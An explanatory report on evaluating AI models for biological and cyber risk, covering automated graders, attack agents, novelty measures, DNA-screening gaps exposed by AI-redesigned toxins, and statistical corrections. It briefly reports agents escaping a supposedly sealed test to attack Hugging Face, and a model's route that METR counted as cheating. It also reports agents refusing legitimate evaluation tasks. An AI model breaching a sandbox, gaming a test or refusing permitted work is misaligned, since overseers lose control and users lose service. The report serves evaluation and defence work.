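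A biologist can notice when a model gives information that nobody requested, but an automated grader could miss it if its rubric covers only the original question. In April 2026, David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, described a chatbot that gave him steps he had not asked about. For example, if someone asks how long yeast keeps in a refrigerator and the model also explains how to revive it, a grader checking only for storage times would not record the extra instructions. A rubric item on unrequested information would help, but the grader would still have to identify which extra details matter.

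Refusal rates don't answer this question either. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of its questions on human pathology and molecular biology. Both scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered, but at a 90% refusal rate, a score covers only one question in ten. The refusals also don't show that the safeguards work well, since it is easy to block most questions on a subject and the dangerous ones may still get through.

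Results can also differ between single prompts and conversations. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 in longer conversations about biological weapons. On single requests, it gave harmless replies slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly because of questions about illegal substances. An overall safety score could hide the improvement in biology.

The biologists who red-teamed Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1 used versions without safeguards, so their ratings don't show how much help the protected models would have given them. The biology sections of those models' cards also don't report whether an automated grader agrees with experts on what counts as usable help. The AI Security Institute's petunia test comes close to measuring that agreement, but it covered complete instructions for a harmless project, not partial answers from a model that withholds some information. A direct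 check would have experts and the grader rate the same replies from a protected model, including partial refusals and unrequested details, and would report their agreement on those difficult cases separately.

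## Can automated designs find dangerous pathways that nobody listed beforehand?

Automated designs are good at producing new versions of a threat that someone has already described. There is much less evidence that they can find a threat nobody has described, and most current tests wouldn't reveal it if they did.

### Variety, coverage and novelty

Suppose a museum's security team lists four ways a thief could get in: the front door, the skylight, a stolen staff pass or a bribed guard. An attack agent that finds 500 ways to force the front door has produced variety, meaning many versions of one known attack. An agent that tries the door, the skylight and the pass has 75% coverage, because it has examined three of the four listed routes. Novelty means finding a route missing from the list, such as hiding in a cupboard until the museum closes.

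Whether a route is novel in this sense depends on who wrote the list. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a supposedly sealed test, they used an escape route that the people running the test had evidently failed to block. Other security specialists may have known about it for years, but it still mattered because an evaluator who builds safeguards from a list leaves unlisted routes open.

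Common measures of diversity capture variety. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that would correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and flattery. They sorted each proposed method into one of the families common in published research, then calculated the Shannon entropy of the result:

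H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of proposals in family i. The entropy is 0 when every proposal comes from one family and highest when the proposals are spread evenly across families.

Suppose an agent makes 98 of its 100 attacks on the museum through the front door and two through the skylight. The entropy of its choice of routes is 0.14 bits. If the agent splits its attacks evenly between the two, the entropy rises sevenfold to 1 bit, although both routes were already on the list. Suppose another museum has eight listed routes and an agent spreads its attacks evenly over them, which gives 3 bits. If the agent replaces 1% of its attacks with a route nobody had listed, the entropy rises only to 3.05 bits. If the scorer has to put every attack into a known family, the score doesn't show the new route at all.

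Novelty scores have limits too. Ackerman's panel rated answers for novelty from 0 to 5, but every answer responded to a prompt already on the list. Mao and colleagues built a system that counts the kinds of weakness it has already found and looks for others. This prevents repetition, but a weakness missing from the system's records may still be familiar to any specialist.

### What a prewritten rubric misses

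A rubric for the museum might give points for defeating the lock, silencing the door alarm and avoiding the guard at the entrance. A plan to hide in a cupboard does none of these, so it scores zero even if it would work better than a plan with full marks. The AI Security Institute's biology grader had the same problem when valid methods were missing from its rubric.

The evaluator could add a rubric item for "any other workable route". The grader would then have to judge whether an unfamiliar plan would work, with no guidance from the expert who wrote the other items. It might reject a workable plan because it looked odd, or accept an unworkable one because it was well written.

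Checking only the end result avoids this problem. A capture-the-flag exercise, for example, can give credit for any route that reaches the flag, including one its designers never imagined. However, the designers may count that route as cheating, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol, and so overlook the most inventive attacks. Biology evaluations can rarely check the end result, so the grader usually has to judge the route.

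### Chains that cross several fields

Some threats would combine biology, computer security and logistics. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of threat pathways and defences, discusses three protections that DNA suppliers use: screening the ordered sequence, verifying the customer and monitoring patterns across orders. A molecular biologist could judge the sequence screening, but might know little about identity fraud or the suppliers' computer systems. No single expert can grade a plan that involves all of these, and no reference answer exists because nobody has carried out the whole plan.

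An evaluator could split the chain into stages and send each to a different specialist. Suppose there are five stages and each specialist is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five verdicts will be right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Someone also has to judge, at each of the four transitions between stages, whether the result of one stage is good enough for the next to begin, and that may fall outside every specialist's field.

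Experiments that combine even two fields are rare. The RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven leading models could choose and operate specialised biology software. Many scored around 80% when asked which tool performed a given function. Every model did worse when it had to work out which functions a realistic scenario required. Refusals don't explain the drop, since models that answered nearly every question also did noticeably worse.

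This result matters for finding unlisted threats because such a threat is often a familiar tool used in an unfamiliar situation. The models could identify what the tools did but were less good at recognising where they applied. But the scenarios were written in advance, so the study didn't test whether a model could generate one itself.

Lee and colleagues also had agents operate two of the tools. When the agents failed, it was often because they handled data poorly or struggled to work without supervision. Adding biological detail to the instructions didn't reliably help. A biologist who graded only the science could therefore miss why many runs failed, and might not be able to predict what information would help an agent succeed. The evaluation would need someone who understands both the biology and the software, or two specialists who examine the same run together.

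### Estimating what nobody found

Evaluators can sometimes estimate how many weaknesses they have missed by comparing two searches. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, then see how many of the next catch are already marked. For weaknesses, the formula is:

estimated total = (found by first search × found by second search) ÷ found by both

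Suppose agents find 40 weaknesses in a system, experts find 20, and 10 are on both lists. The agents found half of the weaknesses that the experts found. If they also found half of all the weaknesses in the system, the total is 80 (40 × 20 ÷ 10). The two lists together contain 50 different weaknesses, so about 30 would be on neither.

Suppose the evaluator saves money by running the same agent twice instead of hiring experts. One run finds 40 weaknesses and the other finds 38, with 36 in common. The estimated total is about 42 (40 × 38 ÷ 36). The two runs found 42 different weaknesses between them, so almost nothing seems to be left. But if the system really has 80 weaknesses, the evaluator has missed 38 of them.

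The formula assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that a weakness found by the first search is no more likely than the rest to be found by the second. Two runs of one agent violate this assumption because they use the same model and tools and tend to miss the same weaknesses. The large overlap shows that the agent is consistent, but under the formula it counts as evidence that the search was thorough.

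The agents in Chen and colleagues' study also tended to find the same solutions. One basic approach accounted for 98% of the methods they proposed for flattery, and 95% for power-seeking. The agents could read one another's results, which probably explains some of the similarity, but the researchers attribute it to the dominant published research, which agents working separately would still have learned from.

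Evaluators who isolate agents to make their searches more independent may also find fewer weaknesses. When Chen and colleagues stopped agents from sharing results on flattery, the agents' best method achieved 17.1% of the possible improvement, compared with 23.3% when they shared. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference may be due to chance.

Comparing agents with experts is better than comparing an agent with itself, but some weaknesses are easier for everyone to find. Suppose a system has 120 weaknesses, 40 easy to find and 80 hard. The agents find 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, or 40 in total. The experts find 30% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, or 20 in total. If neither group influences the other, about ten weaknesses will be on both lists. These results nearly match those in the first example, but about 70 weaknesses remain unseen instead of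 30.

The estimated total can also be too high if people and agents tend to miss different weaknesses, because this reduces the overlap. In Lin and colleagues' test on a university network, this happened because they had different tools. Chance also affects the estimate more when the overlap is small. With ten weaknesses in common, a rough 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 51 to 103, even if the assumption of independence holds.

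A small overlap between the agents' and experts' findings is therefore a warning that many pathways may remain unfound, but a large overlap is only weak evidence that few remain. The method can't count pathways that neither group had any chance of finding. Someone also has to decide when two findings are the same, because an agent that lists 20 versions of one weakness as separate findings will distort the estimate.

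### Who thought of the redesigned toxins

In one well-documented case, a person thought of a new threat and software showed how serious the gap in the defences was. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for dangerous sequences. *Beyond sequence similarity*, a 2026 paper on these checks, describes them as limited tests that can rule out known dangerous sequences and close variants. The checks therefore have the same limitation as an evaluation based on a list.

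According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, wondered in autumn 2023 whether freely available AI protein-design tools could rewrite known toxins so that the screening software would no longer recognise them. On a Microsoft podcast, Horvitz recalled that he needed a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity, and put the question to his colleague Bruce Wittmann as a challenge.

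The design software then produced thousands of versions of one toxin. Two major DNA suppliers ran them through their screening, which missed them. The project later grew to more than 75,000 versions of hazardous proteins, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues worked with suppliers and other specialists to update the screening, then published the results in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). The updated screening software flagged 97% of the redesigned versions, according to *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*.

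Horvitz came up with the idea, and the software generated thousands of varied designs, which nobody could have done by hand. This made the software essential for showing that the gap was real and for testing the fix. But it was a design tool that nobody had asked to look for threats, so the case doesn't show that a language model would have failed to think of the idea.

Once this threat was on the list, testing variations of it became much easier. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, the same team tested four updated screening tools against a further variation. Two handled it without changes, and upgrades improved the others. Such testing suits automation because the screening software shows immediately whether it has flagged an order.

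There was no such check on whether the redesigned proteins would be harmful. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told WBHM that the team had not made any of them, and that treaties on biological weapons might prevent such a test. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, a follow-up by Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues that used harmless stand-ins, describes the true severity of the original weakness as unclear for the same reason. Nobody knows how many of the 75,000 designs would have worked. Casadevall also asked which vulnerabilities remain unknown. The 97% detection rate can't be used to answer that, because it covers only versions of a threat that someone had already identified.

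### What human red-teamers miss

People also overlook threats. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or do closely related work. They found that subtle risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after a product's release, and that resistance and inertia within organisations made red-teaming less effective. A tester who notices an unlisted risk may therefore still have trouble getting anyone to act on it.

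These interviews are only indirect evidence about biosecurity and hacking, because the participants dealt mainly with harmful content. More than half also had less than a year's experience of red-teaming. But the finding on timing is worrying for evaluations in hazardous domains. A company can still correct a chatbot after release if it upsets some users, but if the company discovers a route to mass harm only then, it may be too late to prevent that harm.

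Zhang, Suh and colleagues argue in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) that automation makes red-teaming less adaptable because scalable methods rely on broad, predefined attack strategies. They base this partly on their earlier research with content moderators, some of whom struggled to fit automated tools into their work. They want experts to write the original attacks and machines to produce variations, which is roughly how Horvitz and Wittmann divided the work.

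Their argument was stronger in early 2025 than it is now, because Mao and colleagues' system develops its own explanations of why attacks work and doesn't just choose from predefined attacks. But those explanations fell into only a few families, and a core of them recurred across the agents it attacked.

### Can a machine have the original idea?

Two studies from summer 2026 seem to give opposite answers. Both are about AI research rather than threats, and both used Claude Opus 4.8 for their main experiments.

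Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results as they would a conference submission and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

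The reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents gave up on these ideas after weak tests on small or artificial datasets, and didn't find good replacements. One had planned to explore for 36 to 48 hours but stopped after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. David Africa, one of the reviewers, wrote that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

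Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the answers, and may have preferred their own methods. GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same problems when run on one of the questions, so they weren't limited to one model. The researchers disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgment. Developers have since released stronger models.

Some of these failures would matter less in a search for threats, because an evaluator needs a plausible idea for an expert to investigate rather than a publishable paper. Giving up early would matter more, because the evaluator might never hear about a pathway that an agent had wrongly rejected. Asking agents to report every idea they discard, and why, would reduce this risk. But ideas that resemble the experts' own early approaches would mostly help cover what experts already suspect.

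Chen and colleagues' results favour machines more. They asked 28 researchers with AI safety experience to propose ways to correct seven of the ten kinds of bad behaviour, and gave them up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

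The agents could test and revise their ideas repeatedly but the researchers couldn't, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They see it as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose what to measure, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

The agents also had many more chances to get a high score. Their result for each behaviour was the best of roughly 150 methods, while people submitted 30 ideas for seven behaviours, or about four per behaviour. If human and machine ideas were independent and followed the same bell curve, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of four about one. The agents could therefore have won without having better ideas. Being able to test so many is still an advantage, especially as an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

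The study also tested whether agents could be pushed towards less familiar methods. In two extra runs, the agents could use only methods that a language model rated as sufficiently novel. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for flattery and from 42 to 66 for power-seeking, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41. This suggests that agents can move away from their usual approach. However, the same model both screened the methods and scored them, so the higher scores may partly reflect how that model rates novelty. In a separate test of behaviour, the more novel method did much better on power-seeking but worse on flattery.

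These results are hard to apply to threat discovery, mainly because the agents always had a score to improve. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a problem nobody has identified has no benchmark for an agent to work towards. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that research without reliable checks may contain errors that neither people nor agents notice, which leads to false confidence. If an agent searching for threats reports no new pathways, the report would look the same whether it had searched well or badly.

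Chen and colleagues' results therefore apply best to finding versions of a listed threat when a program can check each attempt, as in DNA screening. Kirgis and colleagues' study is closer to a search for unlisted threats, but it covered only two questions, both about AI research, so it provides little evidence about biology or computer security. Refusals are another obstacle. In Lee and colleagues' study, leading commercial models or their filters often blocked tasks involving viral proteins.

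Evaluators could adapt Kirgis and colleagues' design to test threat discovery more directly. Specialists who had found and repaired a weakness, but not yet published it, could give an agent the original system and ask it what might go wrong. If the agent identified the weakness, that would show it can find a pathway missing from every public list. The redesigned toxins would no longer be a suitable test case, because current models have probably read about them.

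## When is an automated result enough, and where should expert hours go?

An automated result that someone has checked is often enough to show that a model is dangerous, but rarely enough to show that it is safe. Expert hours are therefore most useful where an automated test reports nothing, such as on answers that a grader passed or pathways that an attack agent never tried.

### Finding a danger and failing to find one

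The argument for treating the two results differently has four premises:

1. A confirmed dangerous success shows that the capability or weakness exists.
2. This is true whether a person or a machine produced the success.
3. A search that finds nothing is evidence of safety only to the extent that it would have found a danger that was there.
4. Automated searches are usually weaker than a real attacker's.

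If all four are true, an automated search can establish danger but not safety.

The first premise holds only for confirmed results, because automated systems raise many false alarms. Seven of the 22 weaknesses that ARTEMIS reported on the university network were false, and experts downgraded most of the petunia instructions they rechecked. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, about half the flags were wrong, and that share grows as dangerous answers become rarer.

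The asymmetry holds despite this problem because an expert can examine the particular answer or weakness that triggered a false alarm, but has nothing to examine when a danger is missed. In biology, however, confirming a flag usually means asking an expert for an opinion, so an unchecked flag is a reason to consult an expert but doesn't prove danger.

A confirmed success also proves only that the model can do what was tested. Breaking into a simulated network with no defenders doesn't show that it could break into a bank.

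The third premise follows from basic probability. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has a serious weakness. If the search would find such a weakness 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to 9%. If the search would find it 30% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 41%.

The fourth premise is the most debatable. ARTEMIS outscored nine of ten professionals, so its failure to break in would be fairly good evidence that an unskilled attacker working alone would fail too. It would be much weaker evidence about a well-funded team, which could run the same agent for longer and add its own specialists. Evaluators therefore have to specify which attacker they are worried about before judging whether a search was good enough.

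### How much a run of failures rules out

If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with n failures, set this equal to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 300 failures and no successes, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%. After only ten failures and no successes, the evaluator can rule out only rates above 26%. The approximation gives 30% in that case because it is less accurate for small numbers of trials.

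Even a 1% success rate may not be reassuring, because an attacker who also made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that the attacker's chance is below 5%, the evaluator would need about 60 times as many attempts as the attacker makes, with no successes.

The calculation also assumes that the grader detects every success. If it detects only half of them, 300 apparent failures rule out success rates above 2% instead of 1%. If it never detects a certain kind of success, the 300 failures put no upper limit on how often that kind occurs.

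The larger problem is that one agent's attempts are not independent, because they share the same model, tools and gaps in knowledge. The agent also chooses new attempts based on earlier ones, so one wrong conclusion can affect all the rest. Suppose 300 attempts consist of ten approaches with 30 variations each, and all the variations of an approach succeed or fail together. The evaluator then has only as much evidence as ten independent attempts would provide, and can rule out only rates above 26%.

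Nasr and colleagues' contest shows how far off the rule can be. Their automated search failed in nine of the 29 scenarios after up to 800 queries each. An evaluator who treated 800 failed queries as independent would have put the success rate below 0.4%, but at least one person succeeded in each scenario.

Evaluators can make attempts less alike by clearing the agent's memory between runs, switching to a different model or tools, and starting some runs from experts' ideas. Even then, the agent's attempts aren't representative of a human attacker's. Two of the agents on the university network refused the task, and evaluators would have learned nothing about the network's security from further refusals. Repeated runs of one agent make capture-recapture estimates misleading for similar reasons.

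### Correcting a grader with a small expert sample

Evaluators can correct a grader's overall results without having experts read every answer. If a share θ of the answers is dangerous, the grader flags some of those correctly and some of the harmless ones by mistake:

share flagged = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, and which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to language models:

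θ = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The grader in the 1,000-answer example had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 96%, and it flagged 7.8% of answers. Correcting for its errors gives (0.078 + 0.96 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.96 − 1), or 5%, the true share.

Evaluators have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from answers that experts have graded. If the 80% sensitivity estimate is based on the grader catching eight of only ten dangerous answers, its 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%. The corrected rate could then be anywhere from about 4% to 9%.

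Uncertainty about specificity can be even more damaging. If specificity is estimated from 100 harmless answers, of which the grader passed 96, its interval runs from about 90% to 99%. The corrected rate could then be anywhere from zero to 8.5%. It could be zero because, at about 90% specificity, false alarms alone would explain every flag. Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive a rule for dividing expert labels between harmless and dangerous answers. Here it recommends about five harmless answers for each dangerous one, and minimising their variance formula directly gives about nine. That split is best for estimating how common dangerous answers are. An evaluator who mainly wants to know how many the grader misses needs a larger share of dangerous answers.

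Evaluators can sometimes get a more precise estimate by ignoring the automated grader. Lee, Zeng and colleagues compare two uses of the same number of expert labels: correcting a grader that has marked an unlimited number of answers, and having experts grade a random sample on their own. For the example grader, their formula shows that the corrected estimate has about 1.6 times the variance of the estimate from experts alone. On a benchmark of chatbot conversations, none of the seven graders they tested was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat grading by people alone. On an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, was accurate enough.

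### Prediction-powered inference

Evaluators don't have to choose between the two estimates. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a small set of expert labels with a large set of machine predictions. A later version of the method, PPI++, estimates the rate as follows:

experts' rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate on all answers − grader's rate in the sample)

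The weight λ depends on how closely the grader's verdicts follow the experts', and is about 0.5 for the example grader. Suppose this grader flags 7.8% of 10,000 answers. Experts read a random 500 and find that 6% are dangerous, but the grader flagged 9% of those 500. The sample has a higher share of flagged answers than the full set, so it probably has a higher share of dangerous ones too. The method therefore lowers the estimate from 6% to 5.4% (6 + 0.5 × (7.8 − 9)).

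If the grader is useless, λ falls to about zero and the estimate is just the experts' rate. With the example grader and a very large set of machine-graded answers, about 62 expert labels give as precise an estimate as 100 expert labels alone. This saving of about 38% is useful, but it is within the 50% limit that Dorner and colleagues proved for graders no more capable than the model they grade. The method also works for scores on a scale, such as 0 to 10.

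Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of the answers under evaluation, so every new target model needs new expert labels. The older formula seems to need fewer labels because evaluators can measure a grader's sensitivity and specificity once and reuse them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that this reuse is valid even if the new model gives dangerous answers at a different rate, provided the grader's error rates stay the same.

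*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested what happens when graders' error rates differ between the models being compared. Two LLM graders marked two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on general exam questions. In biology, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the graders' raw verdicts put it about 12 points behind. Correcting both models' results with one shared set of error rates increased the error, putting Gemma 3 between 22 and 33 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded the true difference. The graders were little better than chance at judging Gemma 3's answers, but much better at judging Qwen 2.5's.

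PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead at 13 to 15 points. No correction fully made up for such a poor grader. These were weak models answering ordinary questions, so the errors may differ in size in hazardous-domain evaluations, but reusing a grader's error rates across models is risky there too. If the example grader's sensitivity fell to 50% on a stronger model's subtler answers, as before, and the evaluator still assumed 80%, a true rate of 5% would be estimated as 3%, making the new model look 40% safer than an equally dangerous predecessor.

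Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity, with confidence intervals, for each model and making a weaker claim when they look bad, rather than choosing the correction that gives the most welcome answer.

### Five ways to spend expert hours

| Use of expert hours | What it protects against | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and repairing rubrics | A grader's ignorance of the field | Workable methods that no expert foresaw |
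| Auditing a random sample | Biased scores, including missed dangers | Dangers too rare to appear in the sample |
| Reviewing flagged or disputed answers | False alarms | Dangerous answers that every grader passed |
| Seeding attack agents with ideas | Searches that start from too few places | Ideas that neither the experts nor the agents have |
| Open-ended attack by experts | Pathways missing from the list | Anything outside those experts' fields |

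Expert hours usually go to the rubric first, because it affects every answer that the grader marks. A mistake in the rubric also affects every answer. The only way to find one is to have experts grade some answers afterwards, using their own judgment as well as the rubric.

Reviewing only the flagged answers finds most of the dangerous ones but doesn't show how many the grader missed. In the 1,000-answer example, experts who read all 78 flagged answers would find 40 dangerous ones and 38 false alarms, but would learn nothing about the ten dangerous answers among the other 922. Their results would be the same whether the grader had missed none or 500. Reviewing only the answers on which several graders disagree has a similar limitation, because graders that share a mistake will agree.

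To find misses, experts have to read some unflagged answers. A random sample of 150 of the 922 would have an 83% chance of including at least one of the ten. If the experts found none, up to about 2% of the unflagged answers, or 18 of them, could still be dangerous by the 3/n rule. Evaluators can do better by sampling long or technical answers more heavily and adjusting the totals for the uneven sampling. They should also send experts any answers that a safety filter stopped the grader from marking.

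Suppose the evaluator has 40 expert hours and each answer takes five minutes to grade. If experts only grade, they can read 480 of the 1,000 answers. If they read the 78 flagged answers and 150 unflagged ones, they need 19 hours and have 21 left to attack the model themselves. The second plan gives a less precise estimate of how common dangerous answers are, but it gives experts a chance to find a pathway that none of the 1,000 prompts covered. A full laboratory protocol takes much longer than five minutes to judge, so a biology panel would find it harder to fit both tasks into 40 hours.

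A regression like the one Dubois and colleagues propose can help evaluators decide where expert hours should go. If it includes a separate term for each question and grader, it shows where the grader and the expert disagree most. If most of the disagreement comes from a few questions, the experts should fix the rubrics for those questions before they read more answers.

The evidence for seeding attack agents is mixed. After researchers gave it hints, ARTEMIS found weaknesses it had previously missed, but in Chen and colleagues' study, agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own. Seeding is still worth trying because it takes little effort, and one idea can start hundreds of attempts. Open-ended attack is the most expensive of the five and the hardest to repeat, but only there does an expert look for dangers that nobody has yet described to the automated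 system.

### Matching the design to the decision

Automated tests suit comparisons between successive versions of a model, because a grader that is equally lenient with each version hardly affects the comparison. But the grader's leniency may change if a new version writes differently, so experts should grade a small random sample each time. SecureBio guards against models tuned to its tests by keeping some tasks entirely private and comparing scores on them with scores on the rest. It also gives developers only summary scores, so that they can't target particular tasks.

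When a grader screens answers for experts to read, evaluators should accept many false alarms in return for fewer misses. Suppose one vote from the earlier panel of three independent graders is enough to flag an answer. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 of them dangerous, the panel would flag about 307 for experts to read and miss fewer than one dangerous answer on average. Real graders make many of the same mistakes and would miss more, so experts would still need to check a sample of the unflagged answers.

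In a release decision, whether an automated result is enough depends mainly on its direction. If automated tests suggest that a model has crossed a threshold and the developer is willing to apply the corresponding safeguards, biologists' time is better spent testing those safeguards than confirming the result. If the developer wants to release the model with weaker safeguards because the tests found nothing, it needs expert evidence, including results from open-ended attacks on a version without safeguards. This rule is most burdensome for models near the threshold, where both the scores and the experts are least reliable.

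Scenarios that span several specialisms depend most on experts. Programs and automated graders can check individual stages with clear outputs, such as code that either runs or fails, so specialists from neighbouring fields can together judge the transitions between stages.

### Could automation leave fewer skilled experts?

Zhang and colleagues object that automation can weaken the workforce it relies on. They point to content moderation, where social media companies brought in automated tools to process more material at lower cost. Pressure to work faster without better support contributed to high staff turnover. Tools that wrongly flagged harmless posts could also add to moderators' work and distract them from harmful ones. Moderators often developed specialist knowledge, such as how to recognise terrorist material. The researchers fear that red-teamers will lose similar skills and the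 freedom to use their own judgment.

The same thing could happen in biosecurity. Junior biologists learn to judge answers by reading many ordinary ones, and those are the answers an evaluator would automate grading for first. If experts see only the answers the grader flags, they may also come to trust its criteria for what counts as dangerous.

Zhang and colleagues argue from analogy and don't measure red-teamers' skills, so the size of this effect is unknown. They don't want to abandon automation, and suggest, for example, using it to train newcomers on gradually more severe material. Without automation, most answers would also go unread, because 15 graders count as a large panel in this field.

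The objection therefore bears more on how evaluators should automate than on whether they should. A random audit gives newcomers practice on the full range of answers, especially if they grade each answer before seeing the automated grade. Evaluators would have to budget for this, because a company that only wants to cut costs could treat the hours saved as a reason to hire fewer experts.

### What the EU code asks of evaluators

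The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which includes the risk of helping people develop biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. A voluntary code of practice, finalized in July 2025, gives these companies one way to comply. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

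The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces on its website, lets companies use "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated ones, throughout a model's life. These don't have to meet the code's full standards. Before release, companies must carry out a full assessment that includes open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The code doesn't specify whether people have to do the open-ended testing, so a company might argue that an attack agent is enough.

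The code makes the third premise a rule by requiring evaluators in a full assessment to work at least as hard to draw out a model's abilities as the relevant attackers would. Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Examples of suitable qualifications include a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field. The code suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most evaluations. SecureBio had eight calendar days with GPT-5.5, although it used tests it had already built.

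Companies must also bring in qualified outside evaluators unless they searched early and could not find any. They are also exempt if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already passed a full assessment or was on the market before the code. To use this second exemption, a company must foresee no materially different route to harm and know of no other reason to think the risk has grown. The new model must also score no higher than the old one on light benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially increase the risk.

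Anthropic used similar reasoning when it skipped expert tests for Opus 5. The benchmark condition is weak when tests are saturated, so the decision then depends mostly on the other conditions, which require someone to judge what the new model could do.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is vaguer about graders. Its glossary lists ways to show that results are sound, including large enough samples, close inspection of what the model did, and reports of how well human annotators agree. Companies must describe how they scored each evaluation, but the appendix on evaluations sets no standard for how closely an automated grader should match an expert.

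Companies must also give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if it asks. Five samples can help an official understand what a test involved, but they are too few to validate a grader. If an expert checked all five and found no grading mistakes, the grader could still be wrong about 45% of the time.
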